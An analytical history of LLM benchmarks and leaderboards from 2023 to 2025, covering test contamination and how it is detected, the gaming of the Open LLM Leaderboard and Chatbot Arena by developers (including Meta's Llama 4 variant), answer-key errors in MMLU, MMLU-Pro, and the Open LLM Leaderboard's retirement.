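Despite these faults, the leaderboard was a clear improvement on the scores developers published for their own models. It prevented developers from choosing a favorable prompt after seeing the results, which Google had done with Gemini Ultra. One participant in the MMLU thread added that an untuned prompt may be closer to what ordinary users experience.

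The leaderboard's openness was probably more useful than its uniformity. Users spotted the MMLU gap because they could run the benchmark themselves, and a volunteer fixed the code because it was public. The evaluation company Zeno helped find the faults in DROP by reading the models' saved outputs. When a developer publishes only a percentage, a similar error can go unnoticed indefinitely. Even so, the GSM8K fault shows that a public error can distort a ranking for months when thousands of models need retesting.

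Giving every model the same prompt and scoring rule also can't make the comparison neutral. LLaMA-65B's score fell nearly five times as much as Falcon-40B's under the harness's setup. Parupudi suggests publishing the range of a model's scores over several setups along with the usual figure. That would have multiplied the work for a leaderboard that ran on spare computing time, but publishing results from even two scoring methods would have shown readers that Falcon-40B's lead over LLaMA-65B on MMLU depended on the software.

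Another problem with the fixed setup was that every submitter knew exactly which tests would determine a model's rank, and the questions and answers were public. By 2024, Hugging Face had found GSM8K and TruthfulQA in some of the data that developers used for fine-tuning.

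## 2023 to 2025: Test leakage and the gaming of leaderboards

Test questions in fine-tuning data are one of several things that can raise a model's score without a matching gain in ability. The hardest to avoid is accidental contamination. A model can pick up answers from copies of a benchmark on the web, from discussions of it and, in MMLU's case, from the practice exams that supplied many of the questions. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta judged more than 10% of MMLU's test questions to be highly contaminated for Llama 2, and that OpenAI found a quarter of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in GPT-4's training data.

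Developers can also deliberately train on the test questions or on paraphrases of them, which are harder to detect. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the training was deliberate or accidental, because the effect on the model is the same.

Developers can tune a model to a benchmark's style without training on its questions. To raise a model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, they can train it on thousands of similar word problems with whole-number answers, or save several versions during training and keep the one that scores highest on GSM8K. Some practice with a test's format is legitimate, but too much makes the score a poor guide to how the model handles other problems.

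Selective reporting can raise a score without changing the model. A developer tries many prompts, or many versions of a model, and publishes the best result, as Google did when it featured the procedure on which Gemini Ultra scored highest. Even if all the versions are equally good, the highest score will be partly luck.

### What overlap filters miss

Most developers filter their training text for test questions. GPT-3's filter looked for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a test, and GPT-4's looked for any run of 50 characters. These filters are fast, but they miss paraphrases. For example, one GSM8K problem begins with ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day". Yang and colleagues reworded the whole problem, so that the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day". Their version keeps the numbers and the answer but shares no long run of words with the original.

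The filters also raise false alarms on multiple-choice tests. Two different algebra questions can share the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True", which is enough for a match.

Yang and colleagues had a language model reword entire test sets to find out how much paraphrases could matter. They checked that the overlap filter missed the reworded versions and trained small open-weight models on them.

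| Test | Model | Original score | After training on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

For comparison, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and 67.0% on HumanEval. Even training on a Chinese translation of the MMLU questions and options raised Llama 2 13B's score on the English test to 80.9%.

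This is close to a worst case, since the models were trained 16 times over on paraphrases of essentially every MMLU question. Real training data contained far less of MMLU. In part of FLAN, a widely used fine-tuning collection, Yang and colleagues found matches for 76 of the 14,042 test questions they checked, or 0.5%. One of the 76 asks what meat goes in a Reuben sandwich, and the matching text describes the sandwich and asks much the same thing. This is hard to call cheating, because MMLU tests knowledge and any article about Reuben sandwiches would supply the answer.

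Other tests were more exposed. A sample of The Stack, a large collection of code, contained matches for 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems. CodeAlpaca, a dataset generated by an OpenAI model, contained matches for 21. Anyone who trained a model on CodeAlpaca therefore trained it on some of HumanEval's problems, possibly without ever having used HumanEval.

Yang and colleagues found these matches with a two-step method. Software picks out the training texts closest in meaning to each test question, and GPT-4 then judges whether any of them is really the same question. On a trial set from three MMLU subjects, the method caught nearly all the paraphrases, while a filter that looked for matching runs of ten words caught none. The trial was fairly easy because half of it was randomly paired questions, which are simple to tell apart.

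### Near-duplicates in a fully open model

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists solution fragments, discussion threads and synthetic data among the other material that can point a model to the answer after a developer has deleted the exact questions. Until recently, nobody had a good estimate of how common such material was in a current model's training data.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched about 260 gigabytes of text from the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They looked for semantic duplicates, meaning training items that would teach a model to solve a particular test item, even if the wording is different. They found a duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of harder problems from the programming contest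 site CodeForces. No single published filter they tried, including those for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

The figure for MBPP is less alarming than it looks, because the benchmark includes exercises such as flattening a nested list, a routine job that any large collection of code will contain. A leak of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was more serious. At least 49.5% of its test set appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's later-stage training datasets, and the Olmo team reported ZebraLogic scores. The team has since fixed the error.

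Spiesberger and colleagues then measured the effect on scores. They split MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, into halves and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Olmo 3 had therefore learned something about MuSR problems in general, since memorizing answers would have improved its accuracy only on the half it was trained on. But it didn't improve on TrueDetective, a related test. This comparison is weak because Olmo 3 started close to chance on TrueDetective, at 28% against 24% for guessing.

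In another experiment, they mixed duplicates into ordinary training data at about four items in 10,000, their estimate of the natural rate. Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models still gained 10 or 11 points on MuSR problems whose duplicates they had not seen. A small amount of contamination can therefore have a large effect, but the experiment does not show that contamination inflated Olmo 3's published MuSR score, because the search had found no MuSR duplicates in the real data.

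### Asking for the missing option

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so they look for traces of leaked test questions in what the model writes. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, gave models an MMLU question and its correct answer, hid one of the wrong options, and asked for the missing text. A wrong option could be almost anything, so an exact match suggests the model has seen the question before. One question asks which option is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The correct answer is China. When the researchers hid option C, ChatGPT supplied the original wording, "Drug traffickers".

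The researchers first removed questions that would make guessing easy, such as those with yes/no answers, mathematical symbols or similarly worded options. ChatGPT still matched the hidden wrong option exactly in 52% of cases and GPT-4 in 57%. On OpenBookQA, an elementary science test, both did so in only 1% of cases, so they were not generally good at guessing wrong options. As a check, the researchers trained ChatGPT on MMLU's test set, and its exact-match rate rose to nearly 100%.

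The method can miss contamination. Llama 2 13B matched 0% of the MMLU options and Mistral 7B matched 1%, but Deng and colleagues found that most of the other open-weight models they tried repeated the correct answer regardless of the instructions. A low rate may therefore mean that a model failed to follow the instructions. A high rate may mean that the model's training data included the original practice exam but not the benchmark. The rate also doesn't measure how many points contamination added to the model's score.

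Some exact matches also come from guessing. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran the same test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The exact-match rates were much lower on newly written questions than on existing benchmarks. They were still above zero, although no model could have trained on the new questions, probably because options often follow a pattern. New questions are therefore a useful baseline, which the 2023 experiment lacked.

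The methods also give different estimates of how widespread contamination is. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) sampled 513 MMLU questions and found overlapping text for 13.8% of them. The missing-option test flagged an average of 72.5% across six models, counting partial matches. The highest overlap in any subject was 66.7%, in philosophy, but this probably means six questions out of nine, since the sample covered 57 subjects. When the researchers reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points, and by 19.8 in law and ethics. Memorization may explain part of the drop, but an indirect question can also be harder for someone who has never seen the original.

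Another difficulty is that researchers have often validated contamination detection methods on older benchmarks than the ones developers report scores on, according to *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024).

### GSM1k, a fresh copy of a public test

A leaked question raises a score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that between 1% and 47% of the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks were contaminated. Models generally did much better on the contaminated questions in ARC and HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference on MMLU. This comparison is imperfect because questions that circulate widely may be easier.

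Writing a new test that closely matches the old one avoids that problem. OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, in 2021, and by June 2024 the top models scored above 95% on it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced a counterpart called GSM1k. In one of its problems, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants a total profit of $24, so the share price has to reach $44.

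The researchers, who worked at the data company Scale AI, had people write every problem without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The team then removed more problems so that the size of the answers matched GSM8K's, which left 1,205 of the original 2,108 drafts.

A lower score on GSM1k is evidence of overfitting only if GSM1k and GSM8K are equally hard, so the researchers checked this. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, which suggests that GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on little or no data from after GSM8K's release, did about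 equally well on both tests.

Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the models from the French company Mistral did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. A model that scores around 70% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points on 1,205 problems, so a small gap for one model could be due to chance, but a consistent gap across a family is less likely to be.

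The frontier Gemini, GPT and Claude models of 2024 scored about the same on both tests, and some Claude models did better on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because strong models had learned to solve such problems, whether or not they had seen GSM8K. The developers may instead have filtered their training data more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap between its scores, and it would be odd for the company to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

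The weaker models had not simply memorized answers either. Phi-2 scored six points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, so its GSM8K score had overstated its ability. But it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues also investigated why some models had overfitted. As Hendrycks and colleagues had done with GPT-3 on MMLU, they measured how well each model predicted the wording of the test. Models that predicted GSM8K's text better tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order. One of the most overfitted models, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, gave the test text a fairly low probability. Its developers had used a second model to reward good steps in its solutions, which may have taught it what GSM8K's solutions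 look like without showing it the problems. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but almost no gap. Contamination therefore seems to explain part of the overfitting, and tuning to the test's style may explain much of the rest.

### Merged models on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Zhang and colleagues also tested several little-known models that ranked near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Many did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which made up a sixth of a model's average score on the leaderboard.

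The way people built these models helps explain this. Fine-tuning an existing open-weight model costs far less than training a new one, and merging two models costs less still, because a developer combines their parameters, for instance by averaging them, without further training. If one of the originals had trained on test questions, the merged model can inherit the benefit without its developer knowing.

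Public fine-tuning data made this more likely. Yang and colleagues reported that MathInstruct, a popular collection of mathematics problems, had matches for 769 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a harder benchmark than GSM8K. Someone could download such a collection in good faith, train on it and publish a contaminated model for others to merge.

Hugging Face ran submissions for free, so developers could try several combinations of models, see which scored best and merge the winners again. Repeating this for 20 rounds favors whatever raises the average on six fixed tests, including contamination and luck, even if the developers are honest.

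Hugging Face relied partly on users to catch contaminated models. Users could report a model in a public discussion, and the leaderboard marked it as flagged. This worked best when a developer had named the training data, because users could then search it for test questions. Contamination was harder to trace in a model merged from other merged models, which might be several steps removed from the contaminated dataset. Searching also could not catch a model tuned only to the style of the tests, because its training data contained no test questions.

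### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Yang and colleagues recommended replacing fixed tests with fresh questions for each evaluation. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, comes close to this because its users write the questions. A user enters a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site calculates scores from these votes with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method familiar from sports rankings. It gives each model a strength, π, such that

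P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The leaderboard shows these strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of d points means

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the votes, and a ten-point lead to 51.4%. A model's score accounts for the strength of its opponents, so two models can be compared even if they have never been matched against each other.

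When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for its Maverick model, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the model in the Arena was not the one people could download. Meta's announcement had mentioned an "experimental chat version", and the Arena's operators, by then called LMArena, said that Meta had customized it to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, promised to update its rules and said that Meta should have made the customization clearer. It also added the public version, which was in 32nd place on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long-context tasks*.

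Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but his account fits what testers had already found. Meta had tuned a model to voters' taste, then used its score to promote a different model that they liked much less.

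### How the best of many equal variants gains points

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the customized Maverick had been one of many variants. They counted 27 private Meta variants in the Arena before the release of Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could watch the votes and publish only the variant it preferred.

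Suppose that N variants are equally good and that each score has a random error with standard deviation s. On average, the best of the N scores will exceed the true level by

bias = s × c_N

where c_N is the expected highest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the bias in Arena points for two sizes of error:

| Variants | c_N | Bias if s = 11 | Bias if s = 5 |
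|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

The first few variants add the most bias. More votes reduce the bias because s is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so four times as many votes cut the bias in half.

An error of 11 points is realistic for a model with relatively few votes. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each plus or minus about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

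LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the difference between the identical copies' scores was within the margin of error. This is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that error.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the bias. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Under the formula above, these gains would require s to be about 65 and 27, respectively. LMArena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which matches the last row of the table for s = 5. LMArena's figure is the more believable estimate of the gain from luck alone. A larger spread makes sense only if the variants really differ in quality,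 in which case choosing the best one is not an error. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note presenting the operators' case, makes this distinction and adds that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

That defense assumes that the public gets the variant that won, which did not happen with Maverick. Eleven points can also matter when the leading models are close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in the ranking for November 16 to 22, 2026, the top two models scored 1527 and 1520, the third 1513 and the seventh 1503. Another 11 points would have lifted the seventh model to third, though IT之家 warns readers to treat differences within the margin of error as ties.

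LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive, since luck during testing doesn't carry over to them. If the old votes still count, however, a bias of 11 points after 3,000 votes would only shrink to roughly 6.6 after another 2,000. LMArena had been publishing scores once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. It announced that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

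### Unequal data and the operators' reply

Private testing also gives developers data, because each contest sends them a user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of its contests and accused the study of leaving out models like Llama. But the study's two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that it deliberately showed the best models more often to give users better replies.

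Old prompts are useful to developers because some of them recur. Of the Arena prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To see what a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different shares of Arena data. They tested each version on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult user prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge its replies against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

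| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena objected that this was not evidence about the Arena itself, since Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had cited a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but that correlation comes from ordinary models and may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that training on such data helps with the kind of prompt Arena users write, but it doesn't show how many places a model would climb on the Arena leaderboard.

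Whether this counts as gaming is also debatable. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators said it was "a positive thing" if testing and data helped models suit millions of people's preferences. This is persuasive to the extent that Arena users resemble other users. Singh and colleagues note that a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer, and that the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. A model that suits Arena users could therefore still be a poor fit for other users, such as law firms.

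The researchers found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, while the official list of retired models had only 47. The operators had retired 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones, which is not a large difference. The lack of notice matters more than this gap, because users' prompts change over time and a retired model keeps a score from older, possibly easier prompts. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others.

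Cohere competes with the companies it criticized, and its staff began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared less often than proprietary ones. LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It added that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that Cohere had tested nine in 2025. It still promised to state that everyone could test multiple variants and to mark retired models, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear on both points.

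The operators have since gained a commercial interest too. By June 2026 the company, now called Arena, was selling evaluations at a rate of $100 million a year, as Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). Its customers presumably include some of the developers it ranks.

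## 2024 to 2025: Corrected tests, harder tests and the end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Contamination and selective reporting inflate scores, and mistakes in the test itself can also make them wrong. A few errors in the answer key hardly matter when the best model gets 60% of the questions right, but they matter more when several models are within a point of each other near the top of the scale. MMLU had reached that stage by the spring of 2024. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% in March 2023, and more than a year later *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the largest Llama 3 model all scored between 86% and 87%.

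### Checking MMLU by hand

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They first judged whether the question was clear and complete, then whether the options were clear, and then how many options were correct. If exactly one was, they compared it with the answer key. They also searched for each question's original source to see what answer it gave, but they could overrule it. The 5,700 checked questions make up MMLU-Redux, a dataset that labels the faulty questions but leaves their wording and answer keys unchanged.

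| Fault | All of MMLU (estimate) | Virology sample |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 14% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 2% |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 4% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% | 4% |
| Wrong option in the key | 1.42% | 33% |
| Any of these | 6.49% | 57% |

Many of the wrong answer keys in virology are for simple questions, such as one about what a pandemic is, so the mistakes probably arose when someone copied the questions from a textbook. Virology has only 166 questions and contributes about 0.7 percentage points to the overall error rate of 6.49%. Professional law contributes about two points, because it has 1,534 questions and 18% of its sample was faulty. The experts found no faults in nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics.

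*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a copying error can make an answer key wrong. A college chemistry question asks how long some carbon nuclei take to reach a certain state. MMLU's version lists a formula from the question as option A, which pushes the real options down one place. The key still gives B, which is now 72.0 seconds, but the correct answer, 56.6 seconds, has moved to C.

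Other faults are harder to identify with certainty. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16" without showing it. Two reputable sources disagree about the answer to a question on corruption in Ethiopia's political parties. When three people checked the same questions in five subjects, they agreed perfectly about which formal logic questions were faulty but noticeably less about those on human sexuality. The 6.49% figure therefore depends partly on who checked the questions, and the sample size adds a margin of error of about one percentage point either way.

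### What the errors do to scores

Suppose a model knows every subject perfectly. It loses the 1.42% of questions with a wrong key. Its results on the other 5.07% of faulty questions depend on luck, since it may have to choose between two correct options or guess what an unclear question means. If it matched the key on all of them, it would score 98.6%. If it did no better on them than random guessing, its score would be

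100 − 1.42 − 0.75 × 5.07 = 94.8%

MMLU's ceiling is therefore probably somewhere between 95% and 98.6%.

When an answer key contains errors, a model that has memorized the test can score higher than one that knows the material. Truong and colleagues found a computer security question that asks which of four terms is not a classic security property: confidentiality, availability, correctness or integrity. The right answer is correctness, but the key lists availability. A model gets the point only if it has memorized the wrong answer or happens to make the same mistake.

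Gema and colleagues saw a possible sign of such memorization in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. But only three of the 31 faulty questions in those two samples have a wrong answer key. Another 20 have more than one correct option, so a model could easily match the key by knowing the subject.

Their evidence that errors change rankings also needs to be read with care. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first when they counted only the sound questions, but the 16th place was among all the models on HELM's leaderboard and the first place was among only ten. The virology sample had 43 sound questions, and Llama tied with three other models at 40 correct answers, one more than the next three models. In human sexuality, GPT-4's score fell from 91% to 43%, which removing faulty questions cannot explain.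 A score of 91% on the subject's 131 questions means about 12 wrong answers, while 43% on the 83 sound questions means 47, so the two scores must come from different sets of replies.

The rise in the virology scores is more convincing. All ten models scored between 55% and 60% on the full subject and between 86% and 93% on the sound questions, so most of their apparent weakness in virology came from faulty questions.

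Gema and colleagues also tried to automate the checking. Claude 3 Opus, given passages from a search index, caught 84% of the faulty questions, but it flagged so many sound ones that people would still have had to review the results.

### The error rates in the AI Index

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a much wider range of error rates, from 2% of questions on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K. These figures come from Truong and colleagues, who did not estimate the share of invalid questions in a whole test.

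They looked for suspicious questions in the results of 40 to 91 models on each of nine tests. They assumed that a test measures a single ability, in which case the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

where θ is the model's ability and z the question's difficulty. Stronger models should then do better on every question, so results on any two questions should not be negatively correlated. A question that weak models tend to get right and strong models wrong breaks this pattern, and a wrong key is one possible reason. The researchers ranked the questions by how badly they fit, and experts read the 50 most suspicious ones in each test.

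Their paper reports the percentage of those 50 questions that turned out to be invalid, and the highest figure is 84%, or 42 questions. The AI Index therefore seems to have printed the number of invalid questions as a percentage, giving 42% for 42 out of 50 in GSM8K and 2% for two out of 50 in MMLU Math. Its chart also includes 9%, 23% and 31%, which cannot be shares of 50 questions because each question counts for 2%. Even the correct percentages would be poor estimates for the whole tests, since the experts read only the questions most likely to be faulty.

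Truong and colleagues cite an earlier review that found about 5% of GSM8K questions invalid, although the labels they took from it mark 88 of 997, or nearly 9%. Their own expert found 16 more. Their definition of an invalid question is also broader than the review's, because it includes questions where HELM's software marked correct answers wrong. One question asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, and the software accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, and all but about two had scoring faults. Better software would fix most of these without changing the test.

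The figure of 31 in the AI Index's chart refers to the five MMLU subjects that HELM originally used. If it is the number of invalid questions, at least 5.5% of the 565 questions in those subjects are invalid. This is consistent with Gema and colleagues' samples from the same subjects, which suggest about 8%.

Errors can also distort rankings when most models score close to the maximum. In the earlier review of GSM8K, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before the correction and second after it.

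### MMLU-Pro

Correcting the answer keys would raise the highest achievable score on MMLU by a few points but would not make the questions harder. Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to fix errors and increase difficulty. They ran eight small open-weight models on MMLU and dropped every question that more than four of the models got right. This removed 5,886 of 13,937 questions, including more than half of those in history and psychology but only 16% of those in mathematics.

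Models usually fail a question whose answer key is wrong, so the filter tended to keep these faulty questions along with the hard ones. This made the next steps more important.

The team added science and engineering problems from a study website and two existing datasets. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote extra wrong options to bring each question up to ten. Experts checked the answers and removed questions that lacked information or did not suit a multiple-choice test. Gemini 1.5 Pro then looked for supposedly wrong options that might be correct, and experts decided which to delete. Among the questions from MMLU, the review found 350 wrong answers, 385 unsuitable questions and 1,953 supposedly wrong options that were correct, most of which were apparently added by GPT-4 Turbo. Gema and colleagues reported that some of MMLU's errors remained.

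The finished test has 12,032 questions in 14 fields. Because of the deletions, only 83% of them have all ten options, and guessing scores slightly more than 10%. The table compares five models on both tests, with and without chain of thought:

| Model | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, chain of thought | MMLU-Pro, direct answer | MMLU-Pro, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
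| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0% | 79.4% | 47.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 33.7% |

With chain of thought, GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 2.2 points on MMLU and by 8.9 on MMLU-Pro, so the new test separated strong models much better.

Part of the fall in scores comes from fewer lucky guesses. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 62.5% with four options and 55% with ten. GPT-4o has fewer questions to guess on, and by the same calculation, fewer lucky guesses explain only about two of the 16 points it lost when tested with chain-of-thought prompting. Most of its fall must have come from harder questions and more plausible wrong options.

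Chain of thought also helped much more on MMLU-Pro, where it added 19.1 points to GPT-4o's score, than on MMLU, where it added 1.5. Wang and colleagues write that it hurts models on MMLU, but in their results it helped two of the five models, and GPT-4 Turbo's loss was negligible. They attribute the larger gains on MMLU-Pro to questions that need more reasoning, which is probably the main reason, since many of the new problems involve long calculations. But they changed the questions and the number of options together, so the extra options may also have contributed, because a model that writes out its reasoning can use it to rule out nine wrong options on a question of fact.

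MMLU-Pro was less sensitive to prompt wording too. Across 24 reasonable prompts, a model's score typically varied by four or five points on MMLU and about two on MMLU-Pro. Experts who examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on MMLU-Pro attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to arithmetic and only 2% to errors in the test's answers.

MMLU-Pro's extra room for improvement did not last long. By early 2026 the leading models scored above 87% on it, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*. Scores on the original MMLU had stalled at about that level in 2024.

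### The leaderboard's second version

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Models had reached the human baselines on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and the company also cited contamination and the errors that the MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro teams had found. The new tests were:

| Test | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam answers, usually from ten options |
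| GPQA | Answers to very hard science questions written by specialists |
| MuSR | Solutions to murder mysteries and other problems of about 1,000 words |
| MATH, level 5 | Solutions to the hardest problems from high school competitions |
| IFEval | Text that obeys exact instructions, such as including a given keyword |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Answers to 23 BIG-bench tasks that models had once found difficult |

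Hugging Face spent a couple of weeks checking the software and the models' replies by hand to avoid repeating the faults of the first version. It also let users vote on which models to test first, because under the old system someone who submitted many variants at once could hold up everyone else.

Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct led the first ranking with an average of 43.0, followed by Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct with 36.7 and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-3-medium. A news report, *Challenging Human-Level Models*, called the result "a very different picture", while Hugging Face said five models had stayed in fairly stable positions. The old and new rankings didn't cover the same models. Hugging Face had started the new one with a hand-picked list of popular models, so some of the experimental merges near the top of the old leaderboard may have been missing only because nobody had evaluated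 them yet.

Some models that did well on GSM8K scored near zero on the new mathematics test, MATH, which required answers in a very specific format. When Hugging Face rescored the test in February 2025 with software that recognized more formats, the average rose by 4.66 points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. Some of the scores near zero may therefore reflect formatting failures rather than overfitting to GSM8K.

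### How normalisation can reverse a ranking

The first version of the leaderboard ranked models by their average raw percentage. The second used the average normalised score, in which random guessing scores 0. One raw percentage point equals 1 normalised point on a test with written answers, 1.11 on a test with ten options and 2 on a test with two options.

Suppose models A and B take one test with written answers, where guessing scores nothing, and one with two options, where guessing scores 50%:

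| | Written answers | Two options | Raw average | Two options, normalised | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 52 | 26 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 25 | 0 | 5 |

A leads on raw scores because it did better on the two-option test. But its 52 is barely above the 50 expected from guessing, and normalises to 100 × (52 − 50) / 50 = 4. B's 40 would become −20, but scores below chance count as 0 here. After normalisation, B leads because it scored above chance on the other test.

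The order in this example depends on how scores below chance are counted. If B kept its −20, its average would be −5 and A would still lead. Counting such scores as 0 is reasonable, since a model with no relevant knowledge would score at chance on average, and a score below that often comes from bad luck. But lucky scores above chance are kept, so a model that guesses every answer will on average finish slightly above 0.

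Normalisation also changed which two tests had the lowest average scores, from MATH and MMLU-Pro to MATH and GPQA, because most models scored close to chance on GPQA. Llama 3 70B Instruct had a normalised score of only 4.9 on GPQA, compared with 19.7 for the version without instruction training. GPQA questions have four options, so these scores correspond to about 29% and 40% of questions answered correctly. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive fine-tuning had made the model lose some of its expert knowledge.

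### The closure in March 2025

The second version lasted about nine months. On March 14, 2025, the user burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it among the evaluation team's archived projects, with more than 11,000 models tested since 2023.

The post presented the closure as an opportunity for many groups to "share the load" instead of relying on one company to evaluate every model. It recommended Chatbot Arena as the first place to look for the best model, along with specialized leaderboards for tasks such as understanding images and acting as an agent. The following month, Singh and colleagues published their criticism of the Arena's private testing.

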